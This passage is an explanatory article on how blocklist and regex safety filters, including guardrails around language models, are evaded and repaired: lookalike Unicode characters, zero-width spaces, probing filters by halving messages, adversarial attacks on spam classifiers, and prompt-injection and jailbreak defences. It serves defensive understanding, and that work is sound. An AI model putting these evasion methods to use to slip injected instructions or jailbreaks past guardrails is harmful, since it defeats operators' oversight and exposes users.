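# How known-pattern safety filters are evaded: lookalike characters, misspellings and new wording

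## What a known-pattern filter does

A known-pattern filter is a program that decides what to do with a text by matching it against a fixed list of words, phrases or formulas. Forum operators use these filters to remove swear words, mail providers use them to fight spam, and developers now place them around language models, the programs that generate text in chatbots and coding assistants. Writers evade a filter by changing a text so that it no longer matches anything on the list but readers still understand it. Both the evasions and the fixes follow from how the filter handles text.

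### One message through a toy filter

Suppose a charity receives many scam emails promising grants. Its administrator sets up a filter whose only rule is to block any email containing the word "funding". A message then arrives that begins "Funding approved, reply today".

The mail server receives the message as bytes, which are numbers between 0 and 255. The first word, "Funding", arrives as 70, 117, 110, 100, 105, 110 and 103. The program decodes these bytes into code points, the numbers that Unicode, the international standard for written characters, assigns to characters. Software compares text by comparing these numbers. In UTF-8, the most common way of storing Unicode text, an unaccented English letter takes one byte, which equals its code point, so decoding leaves the numbers for "Funding" unchanged. But "é" has the code point 233 and is stored as two bytes, 195 and 169. A program that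 assumed the wrong encoding would search a different string from the one the recipient reads.

Before matching, a filter can normalise the text, which means rewriting it into one standard form. Even the toy filter needs some normalisation, because its rule begins with a small f (code point 102) and the message begins with a capital F (code point 70). A strict comparison treats those as different characters, so the scam would get through. Lowercasing every message first prevents this. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that does much more: it converts variant Unicode characters to a standard form, collapses runs of spaces, and decodes passages written in Base64, a scheme that represents arbitrary data in ordinary letters and digits.

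The program then compares the seven code points of "funding" with the first seven of the message. If any differ, it moves along one character and tries again, until it finds a match or runs out of text. Production software takes shortcuts but gets the same result. In this message, the first position matches.

When a message matches, the filter takes whatever action the administrator has chosen. The toy filter blocks the email. A gentler version would deliver it with a flag so that a person or a second program can check it. The filter that Ahmed and colleagues describe can also replace the matching passage with a neutral placeholder and let the rest through. If nothing matches, the message passes, which shows only that it contains no listed string.

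### Formulas and lists

The toy rule matches one fixed string exactly. To also catch "fund", "funds" and "funded", the administrator could add three more strings, but it is shorter to write a regular expression, or regex, which is a formula that describes a set of strings. The regex `fund(s|ed|ing)?` matches "fund" followed by at most one of the three endings in the brackets, so it covers "fund", "funds", "funded" and "funding".

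NVIDIA's *Regular Expression Detection Integration*, a manual page for the company's NeMo Guardrails toolkit, has an example closer to real use. The pattern `api[_-]?key` matches "apikey", "api-key" and "api_key", because the square brackets permit an underscore or a hyphen and the question mark makes that character optional. Another pattern on the page, `\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4}`, matches the format of a US Social Security number, which is three digits, two digits and four digits separated by hyphens. It matches a billion different strings. A regex can therefore be very broad, but the developer fixes the set of strings it matches when writing it.

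The charity's filter is a blocklist, which stops whatever is on the list and lets everything else through. The charity could also use an allowlist, which lets through only what is listed, such as mail from addresses in its address book. A blocklist lets in a new kind of scam because nobody has listed it yet, and an allowlist shuts out a new donor for the same reason. Allowlists therefore suit small, closed sets, such as the few commands a piece of software needs. Filters on ordinary prose are nearly always blocklists because nobody can list every acceptable email in advance.

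### Recall, false positives and Scunthorpe

Two numbers describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Ahmed and colleagues count a harmless query as a false positive if their system blocks or alters it, which is the sensible way to count because the user is worse off in both cases.

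Say the charity collects 1,000 emails, 100 of them scams and 900 harmless, and tries three versions of its rule on them. The figures are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Rule | Scams caught (of 100) | Harmless emails flagged (of 900) | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "funding" as a whole word | 55 | 9 | 55% | 1% |
| "funding" anywhere, even inside a longer word | 60 | 18 | 60% | 2% |
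| "fund" anywhere | 75 | 90 | 75% | 10% |

The second rule catches scams about "crowdfunding", but also a shop's notice that it is "refunding" a deposit. The third also catches "refund", "fundraising" and "fundamental". It finds 20 more scams than the first rule but flags 81 more harmless emails, and more than half of the emails it flags are harmless. The ratio of false alarms to catches rises steeply when scams are rarer. If the same 100 scams were spread among 100,000 emails, the third rule's false positive rate of 10% would mean 9,990 false alarms for 75 catches, and the first rule would produce 999 for 55.

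A filter that blocks harmless words because they contain a forbidden string has the Scunthorpe problem, named after a town in the north of England. RISKS Digest (1996), a mailing list on the dangers of computer systems, reported that Doug Blackie entered Scunthorpe as his home town when he tried to register with the internet provider AOL. The registration program rejected it because the second to fifth letters spell an obscenity. After some discussion with AOL's staff in Dublin, he found that the program accepted "Sconthorpe". He got past the filter by changing one letter, and someone trying to evade it on purpose would have tried the same thing.

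The problem continued after the 1990s. The Independent's *Facebook bans users from promoting posts with the word ‘Scunthorpe’ in them* describes a band that could not promote its posts about the town. The band said Facebook seemed to approve such posts on appeal, but the decision on a last-minute announcement could come after the concert.

The obvious way to avoid these false matches is to match only whole words. In a regex, `\b` marks the edge of a word, so `\bfunding\b` doesn't match "refunding". It doesn't match "crowdfunding" either, so the filter again misses the five scams that separate the first two rows of the table. A list of exceptions also works, but only for words that someone has already reported. In 2008 the New Zealand town of Whakatāne had to add its own name to such a list because the filter on its free wireless service, which compared words by sound as well as spelling,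 had matched the first syllable to a swear word. Neither method helps when the listed word itself has an innocent meaning. In 2006 a filter blocked a Manchester man's emails to the local council about a planning application because they mentioned the erection of a building.

Filters for AI systems face the same trade-off. Many of them look for prompt injection, text placed in a model's input to make it follow instructions its operator did not give. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested his own open-source detector, first with its regexes alone and then with an added component that also matches text differing from a known attack in some words. On one public test set, the component raised the F1 score from 0.033 to 0.378 and caused no new false positives among the set's 56 harmless prompts. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines recall with the share of flags that are correct.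 On a second set of 339 harmless prompts, chosen because they use the vocabulary of attacks, the false positive rate rose from 0.9% to 3.8%, an increase that testing on the first set alone would have missed.

### Where the filters sit in an AI system

NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* lists five places to put a filter in a chatbot built with its toolkit: when the user's message comes in, after the system retrieves documents, while it steers the conversation, before and after it carries out an action, and when the model has produced an answer. The toolkit can run regex checks on the user's message, the retrieved documents and the answer.

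Most developers start with the check on the user's message. Red Hat's tutorial *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) does too. Its first defence against prompt injection compares the user's prompt with a single regex, which the heading calls trivial. When a pattern matches in NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit, the user gets a stock refusal and the toolkit stops processing the message.

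Retrieved documents need a separate check. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up passages in a collection of documents and give them to the model along with the user's question. Someone who can add text to that collection, for instance through a product review or a support ticket, can plant instructions that reach every user whose question brings up that passage. A filter on the user's message doesn't check these passages, so NVIDIA's toolkit applies patterns to them as well and drops any that match before the model receives them. Patterns can also be applied to the model's answers. For example, matching the word "confidential" can block an answer that would reveal internal material, whatever the user typed.

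The fourth place is the command line. Coding agents are language models that can run programs on a developer's computer, and their makers let the developer write rules about which commands may run. Anthropic's documentation for its agent Claude Code describes rules that deny a command, ask a person first, or allow it. The software checks them in that order and applies the first match, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrow allow rule. OpenAI's *Rules*, the corresponding page for its agent Codex, lists the outcomes "allow", "prompt" and "forbidden", and the strictest matching rule applies. A Codex rule matches if the command begins with exactly the words in the rule. Allowlists are especially useful here because a developer can name the few commands that an agent may run without asking. But Anthropic warns that a deny or ask rule on command text "isn't a security boundary around the program",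 because a differently written command can start the same program.

### What else guards a model, and why developers still write rules

Two other mechanisms serve a similar purpose. A classifier guard is a trained model that scores text as harmful or harmless instead of applying fixed rules. The one that Ahmed and colleagues run alongside their patterns returns a number between 0 and 1, and the developer picks the score above which the system acts. It can give a high score to a sentence that matches no listed pattern. The other mechanism is refusal by the language model itself, which its developers have trained to decline certain requests and which may do so even without a filter. Such a refusal is part of how the model answers, so it can vary with the phrasing of a request. Anthropic makes this distinction between the model and the program around it for Claude Code, explaining that instructions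 in the prompt shape what the model tries to do, while the program enforces the permission rules regardless.

Fixed rules are fast. Ahmed and colleagues measured a median of 2.1 milliseconds for pattern matching and 18.4 for their classifier. The difference hardly matters for a single chat message, since they estimate that the language model itself takes between 300 and 2,000 milliseconds to answer. It matters more in a service that scans every passage of every retrieved document. Pattern matching also needs no trained model and no graphics processor to run one. In NVIDIA's toolkit, the regex check is built in and needs no further installation.

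Developers probably value a filter's predictability more than its speed. The same text always gives the same result, and NVIDIA's check records which pattern matched, so a developer who gets a complaint can find the responsible rule and change it. Rules are also easy to audit, because colleagues can read them and a team can keep them under version control with the rest of its code. OpenAI lets the author of a Codex rule attach examples of commands that should and should not match. Codex checks these examples when it loads the file, so a badly written rule shows up before it takes effect. Developers can test a classifier on examples too, but they cannot tell from its millions of numerical weights why it flagged one sentence and passed another.

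### Strings and meanings

The filter has all of these advantages because it only compares strings. The person or model behind it works out what the text means, so a message can evade the filter and still be understood. For example, an email offering "money for your project" contains no listed word, but the charity's treasurer understands the offer.

Munirathinam ran his regexes, with the other detectors switched off, on 8,276 attack prompts from three collections that he had not used in writing the regexes. They caught 64.0% of the attacks in one collection, 55.2% in another and 85.2% in the third. The rate varied sharply by type of attack. The regexes caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions, but only between 35% and 45% of those that worked an instruction into a document without any of the usual phrases. These are a developer's figures for his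 own tool, and different rules would give different figures. Other lists of phrases would probably show a split in the same direction, though, since they can only find attacks that use those phrases.

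## How the rules become known, and what secrecy buys

A writer who knows which phrases are on a filter's list can leave them out, so the filter's recall depends partly on who has seen the list. The developer may publish the rules, someone may leak them, or outsiders may work them out from which messages the filter blocks.

### Publication and leaks

SpamAssassin is an open-source spam filter that gives each rule a score and adds up the scores of the rules a message matches. Anyone can download it and read the rules. In a mailing list post, *SA rules adjustment*, Desrosiers (2004) pointed out that spammers could also install the program on their own machines and adjust a message until its score was low enough to pass, and said that this was already happening. Researchers also publish rules when they print their regexes in a paper, as with the five regexes for contracts discussed in a later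 section.

Spammers do not always exploit the rules they can read. SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?* describes a public rule that matches a phrase from a chain letter dating from the 1990s. The rule kept catching spam for years because people who forward such letters copy them word for word. In the discussion in SpamAssassin's *Rules Project*, Loren Wilton estimated that a rule usually lost about 80% of its effectiveness within 16 hours of being posted to the users' mailing list, and was almost useless within a week. He saw no such drop in rules that people could read in the downloadable files but that nobody had posted. Wilton gave no measurements and did not explain the difference. Perhaps spammers learn from a post which of many rules is new and worth their attention.

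Leaks expose rules that the developer meant to keep private. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally released about 512,000 lines of source code for its coding agent Claude Code. Developers who read the code found a regex that matches swear words and complaints in users' prompts, according to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*. The regex apparently records users' frustration without blocking anything, but the leak would also have exposed any blocklist in the same files. Anthropic withdrew the package, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

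Disguising the list offers little protection if the program contains it. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot came with a list of 1,170 hashed words. A hash function turns a word into a code that is hard to reverse, but a computer can hash every word in a dictionary and look for matching codes. New York University's *Banned* describes how Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist there, found the hashes in Copilot. The words included "communist", "liberal" and "Palestine" as well as offensive terms.

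### Finding a rule by testing

Even if a company keeps its rules on its own servers, outsiders can test them by sending messages and seeing which ones arrive. *Spam* (2004), a blog post on jmason.ie by the SpamAssassin developer Justin Mason, describes how spammers opened AOL accounts, sent themselves test emails and changed them until some got through. Users of the game platform Roblox probe its chat filter in a similar way.

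Finding a listed word takes few tests. Suppose a filter blocks a 64-word message because of exactly one word. The tester sends the first 32 words alone. If the filter blocks them, the listed word is among them; otherwise, it is in the other half. Each further test halves the remaining candidates, so the tester finds the word in log2(64) = 6 tests. Doubling the length of the message adds one test, so a 1,024-word message takes ten.

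This calculation assumes that a single word triggers the block. The Chinese messaging app WeChat also lists combinations of keywords and blocks a message only if it contains every part of a combination. If the parts are split between the two halves of the message, both halves pass and halving fails. The tester can instead look for the shortest opening stretch of the message that the filter still blocks. Its last word must belong to the combination. The tester keeps that word in the later tests and repeats the search on the text before it. For a combination of k words in a message of n words, this takes about k × log2(n) tests, or 18 for three words out of 64.

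Real articles are harder to test because they can repeat a keyword or contain several listed combinations. In *An Efficient Method to Determine which Combination of Keywords Triggered Automatic Filtering*, Xiong and Knockel (2019) drew on group testing, the mathematics of finding a few defective items by testing many at once. Their method needed 10.3% as many messages as the earlier method. According to Lantern, a site that summarises censorship research, the average fell from 342.72 to 35.47 messages per news article, and the older method had produced wrong results in 44% of test cases.

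Testers may not even need an account. Knockel et al. had none when they found 173 keyword combinations that the Chinese email service QQMail blocks. They also found that QQMail lets some of these combinations through if the message contains certain other words. These exceptions can mislead a tester, because cutting a message in half may remove the word that was letting it through.

### Filters that add up weights

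Finding the whole list takes more tests. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, point out that n tests are enough to learn which of n candidate words are on a plain blocklist, if the tester adds one candidate at a time to a message that passes.

Most of their paper deals with linear classifiers, which many spam filters used at the time. A linear classifier gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Say the charity's filter gives "funding" 3 points, "urgent" 2 and "meeting" −2, with a threshold of 4. An email with "funding" and "urgent" scores 5, so the filter blocks it. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 3, so the email passes. Because the outcome depends on the total, a tester can't find the rule by looking for a single word that decides it.

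Lowd and Meek therefore gave their attacker an easier goal: to find a message that passes the filter and differs as little as possible from the spammer's intended message. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and can test any others. If the filter checks only whether each word is present, and every change counts equally, the attacker can always find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. This takes a polynomial number of tests, meaning that the number grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of words, such as its square or cube. For features that vary continuously, the attacker can get as close to the minimum difference as desired, again with a polynomial number of tests.

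Reconstructing the filter itself can be much harder. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given word ever affects the result of such a presence-or-absence filter is NP-complete, so no fast general method for it is known. A spammer can thus find a nearly ideal message without learning the filter's weights, and a developer can't assume that a filter is hard to evade just because it is hard to reconstruct.

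A polynomial number of tests can still be large. Lowd and Meek trained two spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and simulated 1,000 attacks on each filter with each of three word lists. The median number of tests ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list. The median attack changed between 10 and 34 words, and even the worst successful attack needed only 50% more changes than the minimum. These medians exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a word that made a difference, which were 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse and expected a spammer with some knowledge of the subject to need far fewer tests.

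### A game between filter and spammer

A year earlier, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) studied a spammer who knows every weight in the filter and so doesn't need to test it. The paper treats spam filtering as a game in which each side knows what the other stands to gain and lose. In the simplest version, the spammer gains 20 points for each spam email that gets through and loses one point for each word added to it, so adding up to 20 words can be worthwhile. The filter is naive Bayes, a linear classifier that derives its weights from how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail.

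They tested this on 481 spam emails and 2,412 legitimate ones. With their lowest penalty for false alarms, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam emails and all 481 after the spammer added words. A second version of the filter accounted for the spammer's strategy. When a message looked harmless, this version calculated which spam emails the spammer would have turned into exactly that message and included their probability in its decision. It missed 93 of the altered emails and flagged no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead of adding words, the ordinary filter missed 408 emails and the second version missed 164.

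The recovery depends on the developer knowing what changes the spammer can make and what they cost, and on the spammer still trying to evade the old filter. Dalvi and colleagues let both sides continue for several rounds, with the spammer learning from the latest filter's decisions each time, and the two sides never reached a stable state. Words that looked harmless in one round turned up in so much spam that the filter began to treat them as suspicious. The spammer then dropped them, which made them look harmless again. Wilton also observed that a SpamAssassin rule that had stopped working sometimes worked again a few months later, and a similar cycle may explain this.

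### What the attacker knows in a test

A defence's test results mean little unless readers know what the attackers knew about its rules. Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of attacker in *AlcaTRAz*. A defence-unaware attacker doesn't know there is a defence and prepares attacks for the model alone. A defence-aware attacker knows that some defence handles the prompts, but not its exact rule. A rule-aware attacker knows the rule and can keep changing an attack until it works against the model and the defence together. Someone who reads a published or leaked blocklist becomes rule-aware at once, while someone who tests the filter gets there gradually.

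AlcaTRAz is a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with requests that its developers trained it to refuse. Rather than matching patterns, it inserts punctuation at certain points in every prompt before the model receives it, because many jailbreaks stop working after small changes to their text while ordinary questions remain understandable. AlcaTRAz's developers found the rule for which characters to insert and where through genetic programming, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidate rules and keeps the best. The result is one fixed rule, so they have to decide whether to keep it secret, as with a blocklist.

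Reš and colleagues tested the rule on 33 models with 22 types of jailbreak. Another language model scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 10 (full compliance with the harmful request). The rule lowered the average score from 6.65 to 4.48 and the share of answers scoring 8 or more from 49.8% to 26.9%. On 1,120 ordinary questions, the average helpfulness score fell only slightly, from 8.62 to 8.35. The model that scored the answers had also guided the search for the rule, so the rule may be partly fitted to that model's way of scoring.

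All of these attacks were fixed in advance, so the experiment tested only attackers who don't know about the defence. Reš and colleagues don't claim that it is robust against an attacker who knows the rule. They have good reason to be cautious, since adaptive attackers had already defeated similar defences, and the jailbreak that best withstood AlcaTRAz is one that an attacker can optimise again against a changed prompt. The paper also prints the learned rule, so attackers can read it. A later section describes adaptive tests that other researchers have run on classifier guards.

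### The argument over secrecy

Kerckhoffs's principle, a standard rule in cryptography from the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, holds that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. A key is a random secret, so an owner whose key leaks can choose a new one. By this standard, a blocklist is insecure from the day it is written because it has no key. Its entries have to be words that scammers use, so the charity can't replace "funding" with a random word once scammers know about the rule.

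People who favour secrecy can accept all of this and still argue that secrecy delays spammers. A spammer who has to test for the rules uses up accounts and messages, and the filter catches spam in the meantime. Wilton's estimate of 16 hours supports them, if it is right. Mason, who argued for openness in the same discussion, agreed that secrecy "can go a long way" against spam. He would have kept information secret if it could help convict a major spammer, and he declined to discuss some other techniques in public.

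But Mason thought that a few months of better filtering at a few sites was usually not worth the secrecy, partly because of what had happened at AOL. Around 2002, spammers began adding random text to their messages so that no two copies were identical. The SpamAssassin team assumed that this was aimed at open-source systems that recognise mass mailings by comparing copies, until they read the documentation for a spamming program and learned that the random text was aimed at AOL's secret system, which used the same method. The spammers had probably cared more about how many inboxes a filter protected than about whether they could read its code.

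Mason also argued that publishing rules creates work for spammers. Most of them don't write their own software, so when a rule detects a flaw in a spamming program, its maker has to fix it and the spammers have to get the new version. SpamAssassin estimates that this can take several months, during which the public rule remains highly effective. Users of pirated copies may not be able to update at all. A rule against a single word brings no such delay, because any spammer can change a word in seconds.

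Public rules also let outsiders check what a filter blocks and object to a specific rule without first having to prove that it exists. Copilot's users had no list of rules to consult. In the GitHub thread *Copilot stops working on gender*, one user reported as a bug that the assistant stopped on code containing words such as "gender", and called the behaviour unexpected and undocumented. A private log of the reasons for each block, such as the one in GFI's *How to determine why the Keyword Filtering Content Filter blocked or allowed*, gives only part of this benefit, because the sender of a wrongly blocked email depends on the administrator's willingness to look.

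The last argument for publication is that outsiders repair rules as well as criticise them. SpamAssassin's developers found that rules that looked excellent on a small collection of mail often had weaknesses that appeared when more people tried them. A team that keeps its rules secret has to find these weaknesses itself, or wait for complaints from people who don't know which rule caused the problem. Mason wanted to send out new rules much faster to limit the advantage publication gives spammers.

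None of these developers compared the same rule in secret and in public, so how long secrecy delays evasion remains uncertain. The case for secrecy seems strongest for a new rule against a current campaign, where even a few days' delay matters. It is weak for a list that stays the same for years, because secrecy keeps leaving errors undetected while the chance that someone has worked out the rules grows. In either case, it is safer to design the rest of the system as if the attacker had the list.

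### Making inference harder

Operators who keep their rules secret can try to slow down testing, most obviously by limiting how many messages an account may send. The table shows how long the tests described above would take with an invented limit of 20 messages a day.

| What the tester wants to find | Tests needed | Days at 20 tests a day |
|---|---|---|
| One listed word in a 64-word message | 6 | 1 |
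| The combination that blocks a news article on WeChat (Xiong and Knockel) | about 35 on average | 2 |
| All listed words among 1,000 candidates | 1,000 | 50 |
| A message that passes a trained spam filter with few changes (Lowd and Meek) | 9,000 to 261,000 (medians) | 450 to 13,050 |

A rate limit thus protects a filter with many weights well, but gives almost no protection to a single listed word. Testers can also share the work among accounts, and 100 accounts would reduce the 450 days to less than five. Operators therefore also need to make accounts harder to obtain. Xiong and Knockel wanted a more efficient method because restrictions on registering WeChat accounts had made testing difficult. These measures also burden honest users, who may have to give a phone number to register and, if the limit is strict, are interrupted when they write a lot. If the operator counts only blocked messages,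 the limit most affects people whose ordinary vocabulary sets off false positives, such as residents of Scunthorpe.

Operators can also reveal less about each block. A vague refusal doesn't help much, because someone searching for the banned term by repeatedly halving a message needs to know only whether each part was blocked. To prevent this, the operator has to hide the block itself. *One App, Two Systems* (2016), a report by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, found that WeChat had stopped notifying users in China when it blocked their chat messages. A tester who also controls the receiving account can still detect blocks by checking what arrives. Ordinary senders may wait for replies to messages that nobody received, and they can't appeal against blocks they don't know about.

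An operator can also let the message through and punish the account later. WeChat bans accounts that send too much sensitive content, according to Lantern. A tester who is banned after sending dozens of messages can't tell which of them counted toward the ban. If each result takes a week, the six steps of the halving method take six weeks, although someone with many accounts can run tests side by side. Even when the filter makes no mistakes, the delay lets harmful messages reach their readers. When the filter does make mistakes, an honest user loses an account without knowing which message to explain.

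The fourth option is to make the filter's decisions partly random. Dritsoula et al. (2017) note that in most previously studied security games, the defender's best strategy is to choose among several defences at random, with calculated probabilities. That result doesn't carry over directly to filters, because those games left out much of what matters in classifying messages.

Applying the rules at random does little to keep a simple blocklist secret. Suppose the charity's filter checks only 80% of messages, chosen at random. A tester who gets a message through can no longer be sure that it contains no listed word, because a forbidden message passes one time in five. But the chance that it passes three times in a row is only 0.8%, so repeating each test up to three times makes the results fairly reliable again. The halving method then takes at most 18 messages instead of 6. Meanwhile, the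 charity lets through a fifth of the scams it would have caught, and a scammer whose email is blocked can send it again. Honest users would see an email blocked on Monday and an identical one accepted on Tuesday, and an administrator who tried to reproduce their complaint might see nothing wrong.

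## Lookalike and invisible characters

A scammer who knows that the charity blocks "funding" can replace one letter of the word with a lookalike character, or insert an invisible one. The email looks the same to the treasurer, but the filter finds no match.

### Same shape, different number

The Latin small "a" has the code point 97, while the Cyrillic small "а", used in Russian and Ukrainian, has the code point 1,072. Most fonts draw both with the same glyph, the shape that appears on the screen. Characters that look alike but have different code points are called homoglyphs.

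Unicode gives lookalike letters from different alphabets separate numbers because it numbers letters rather than shapes. The Latin, Cyrillic and Greek alphabets all have a capital that looks like "B", but its lower-case form is "b" in Latin, "в" in Cyrillic and "β" in Greek. If the three capitals shared a number, a program would have to infer the language to convert them to lower case. Older Russian encodings also kept Latin and Cyrillic letters apart, so merging the lookalikes in Unicode would have erased that distinction whenever someone converted an old file.

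If the scammer replaces the "i" in "funding" with the Ukrainian letter "і", the word's fifth code point changes from 105 to 1,110, so the rule doesn't match. Lowercasing the message doesn't help, because the Ukrainian letter is already lowercase.

Adding an invisible character has the same effect without replacing any letters. The zero-width space, for instance, marks a place where a line may break and is normally not visible. If the scammer puts one after "fun", the word has eight characters, and the fourth has the code 8,203 where the filter's pattern has 100, the code for "d".

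If each of the seven letters has three lookalikes, the scammer has four choices at each position, which makes 4^7 = 16,384 possible spellings, including the original. Each of the six gaps between letters can also be left empty or filled with a zero-width space, which multiplies the total by 2^6 = 64, to just over a million.

Nobody can list a million strings, but a regex can cover many of them. For a seven-letter word, a single rule with four characters in square brackets at each position matches all 16,384 spellings. However, the administrator would have to write such a rule for every word on the list and know every lookalike. *The Lies Characters Tell* (Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu, 2025) found new homoglyphs in a collection of offensive tweets in every year from 2009 to 2022. Repairing the text once, before matching, is usually easier than lengthening every rule.

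### What normalisation repairs

The Unicode Consortium, which maintains Unicode, defines standard forms for text in *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), also known as Annex 15. Converting text to one of these forms turns equivalent strings into identical sequences of numbers. Two of the forms matter most for filters.

NFC deals with characters that Unicode can represent in more than one way. A computer can store "é" as the single code point 233, or as a plain "e" followed by code point 769, an accent that attaches to the letter before it. NFC turns the pair into the single code point. Without this step, a filter with "café" on its list would miss the word in some text whose writer wasn't trying to evade the filter.

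NFKC does the same and also replaces variants of a character with the ordinary version. These include the joined "ﬁ" of some typefaces, the wide Latin letters in Chinese and Japanese text, and the styled letters that mathematicians use as symbols. For example, NFKC turns a mathematical "i" with the code point 120,258 into the ordinary "i", which is 105. For programs that need loose matching, the Unicode Consortium suggests NFKC or its counterpart NFKD, which leaves accents separate. Some of the differences they remove affect meaning. NFKC turns "2⁵" into "25", so a filter should normalise a copy of the message for matching and deliver the original.

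Neither normalization form changes the Ukrainian "і", because it is a separate letter, not a variant of the Latin "i", and changing it would misspell Ukrainian words. They also leave the zero-width space in place. Adding NFKC to a filter therefore doesn't remove the most obvious disguises.

### Comparing skeletons

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), or Technical Standard 39, includes a table of confusables, which are characters that people could mistake for one another. Volunteers and programs collected them, partly by searching common fonts for characters with identical glyphs. The table has about 6,565 entries, according to *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* by the developer paultendo. Each entry maps a character to a prototype, the character or short sequence that represents all its lookalikes. For example, the prototype of the Ukrainian "і"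 is the Latin "i".

A program uses the table to compute a string's skeleton. It first splits accented letters into letter and accent, then deletes normally invisible characters, replaces every remaining character with its prototype, and splits accented letters again in case the replacements introduced new ones. For text in right-to-left scripts such as Hebrew, the program puts the characters in the order they appear on screen before starting these steps. Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical.

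The table shows what happens to five disguises of the charity's word.

| Change to "funding" | After NFC | After NFKC | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical "i" | no match | funding | funding |
| Ukrainian "і" | no match | no match | funding |
| Zero-width space after "fun" | no match | no match | funding |
| Ukrainian "і" and zero-width space | no match | no match | funding |
| Digit 1 in place of "i" | no match | no match | fundlng |

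The first four disguises reduce to the same form, so a single rule catches them. The last one reduces to a different form because the prototype of the digit 1 is a lowercase L. Replacing letters with digits, known as leetspeak, requires other fixes, which the next section covers.

Skeletons can make a filter miss words on its list or flag the wrong ones. The prototype of "m" is the pair "rn", since the two look alike in small print, so the skeleton of "payment" is "payrnent". A filter that computes skeletons only for messages will stop catching "payment", so it must also compute them for its list. Even then, "modem" and "modern" have the same skeleton, so a rule against one flags the other.

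Replacing characters with their prototypes causes more problems for regexes than for word lists. The prototype of 0 is a capital O and the prototype of 1 is a lowercase l, so after the replacement, the pattern for US Social Security numbers in the first section no longer matches any number that contains a 0 or a 1. Number patterns should run on NFKC-normalised text, and only word lists should run on skeletons.

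The order of the steps matters too. paultendo found that NFKC and the confusables table disagree on 31 characters. One is "ſ", the long s of old printed books, which NFKC turns into the "s" it represents and the table turns into the "f" it resembles. If a scammer writes "funding" with a long s at the start, the skeleton is "funding". But if the program applies NFKC first, it gets "sunding", and the f is lost before the skeleton is computed. Lowercasing causes a similar problem. If a scammer writes "loan" with a capital I in place of the l, a program that lowercases first gets "ioan", although the reader sees "loan". The safest approach is to match against several versions of the text, though this takes more computation and creates more chances of a false match.

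The Unicode Consortium warns against using skeletons as a normal form. It designed them for checking whether a new identifier, such as a username or domain name, looks like an existing one. False matches also do less harm there than in searches of prose, because the user can choose a different name.

### Checking for mixed scripts

A program can also check for words that mix scripts, or writing systems, without a table of lookalikes. Unicode records which scripts each character belongs to, so the program can flag any word that has no script common to all its letters. If "funding" is written with the Ukrainian "і", six of its letters are only Latin and one is only Cyrillic, so the program flags it. The check would also flag a Cyrillic lookalike missing from the confusables table.

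A mixed-script check fails when all the letters come from the same wrong script. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of "scope", which a writer can spell entirely in Cyrillic letters. The check also passes mathematical letters, because Unicode treats them as common to all scripts. NFKC converts mathematical letters to ordinary ones but leaves the Cyrillic "scope" unchanged, while the skeleton converts both, so each method catches some of what another misses.

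Banning every mixture of scripts would be too strict, since Japanese writers routinely combine three scripts and add Latin words. The standard therefore defines several levels of restriction. A strict level permits Latin letters alongside the scripts of Chinese, Japanese or Korean. A looser one permits Latin with any one other widely used script except Cyrillic and Greek, whose letters are the easiest to confuse with Latin ones. Harmless names like "Toys-Я-Us" fail at both levels.

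In prose, the program has to check each word separately, because an English email may quote a whole sentence in Russian. This still causes some false alarms. For example, the usual Russian term for a PDF file, "PDF-файл", mixes scripts if the program treats a hyphenated term as one word.

### What the repairs cost in other languages

A filter that handles only English loses almost nothing by deleting invisible characters, but other languages need some of them. Persian letters join up like handwriting, and a character called the zero-width non-joiner separates two letters that would otherwise connect. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a six-letter Persian word that means "names of" without this character and "a letter" with it. In Malayalam, a language of southern India, the word for "eyewitness" is wrong without the non-joiner. The Sinhala name of Sri Lanka contains a related character,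 the zero-width joiner, and looks unacceptable to readers without it. Many emojis, such as those that show a family, also use the joiner.

Deleting these characters from the delivered text would therefore damage the writing of millions of people. Deleting them only from the copy that the filter checks is much less harmful, but it still makes the two Persian words identical, so a rule against one would flag the other.

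The standard also offers a more precise method, which permits the two joining characters only where they can change how a word looks. For example, the non-joiner may stand between two letters that would otherwise connect. Latin letters don't connect this way, so a non-joiner inside "funding" always breaks the rule, while one in a Persian word usually satisfies it. But in Tamil, most of the sequences the method permits look exactly like the same text without the joining character.

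Matching on skeletons also flags innocent text. The Russian word "сор", meaning litter, has three letters whose prototypes spell "cop", so a filter with "cop" on its list would flag the Russian word too. The consortium warns that a search for words with a lookalike in another script will flag many legitimate words in Latin or Cyrillic, because the two alphabets overlap so much.

To reduce the damage, a developer can compute skeletons only for words that mix scripts. That protects "сор" but lets the Cyrillic "scope" through. For domain names, the consortium suggests using context. A Cyrillic word that looks like "circle" is unremarkable in a domain that ends in Cyrillic letters, but a browser might warn about it in front of ".com". Similarly, an email filter could treat a lone Cyrillic word in an English message as suspicious. It would sometimes be wrong about people who switch between languages,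 whom most of these repairs already burden.

### An invisible character in a phishing campaign

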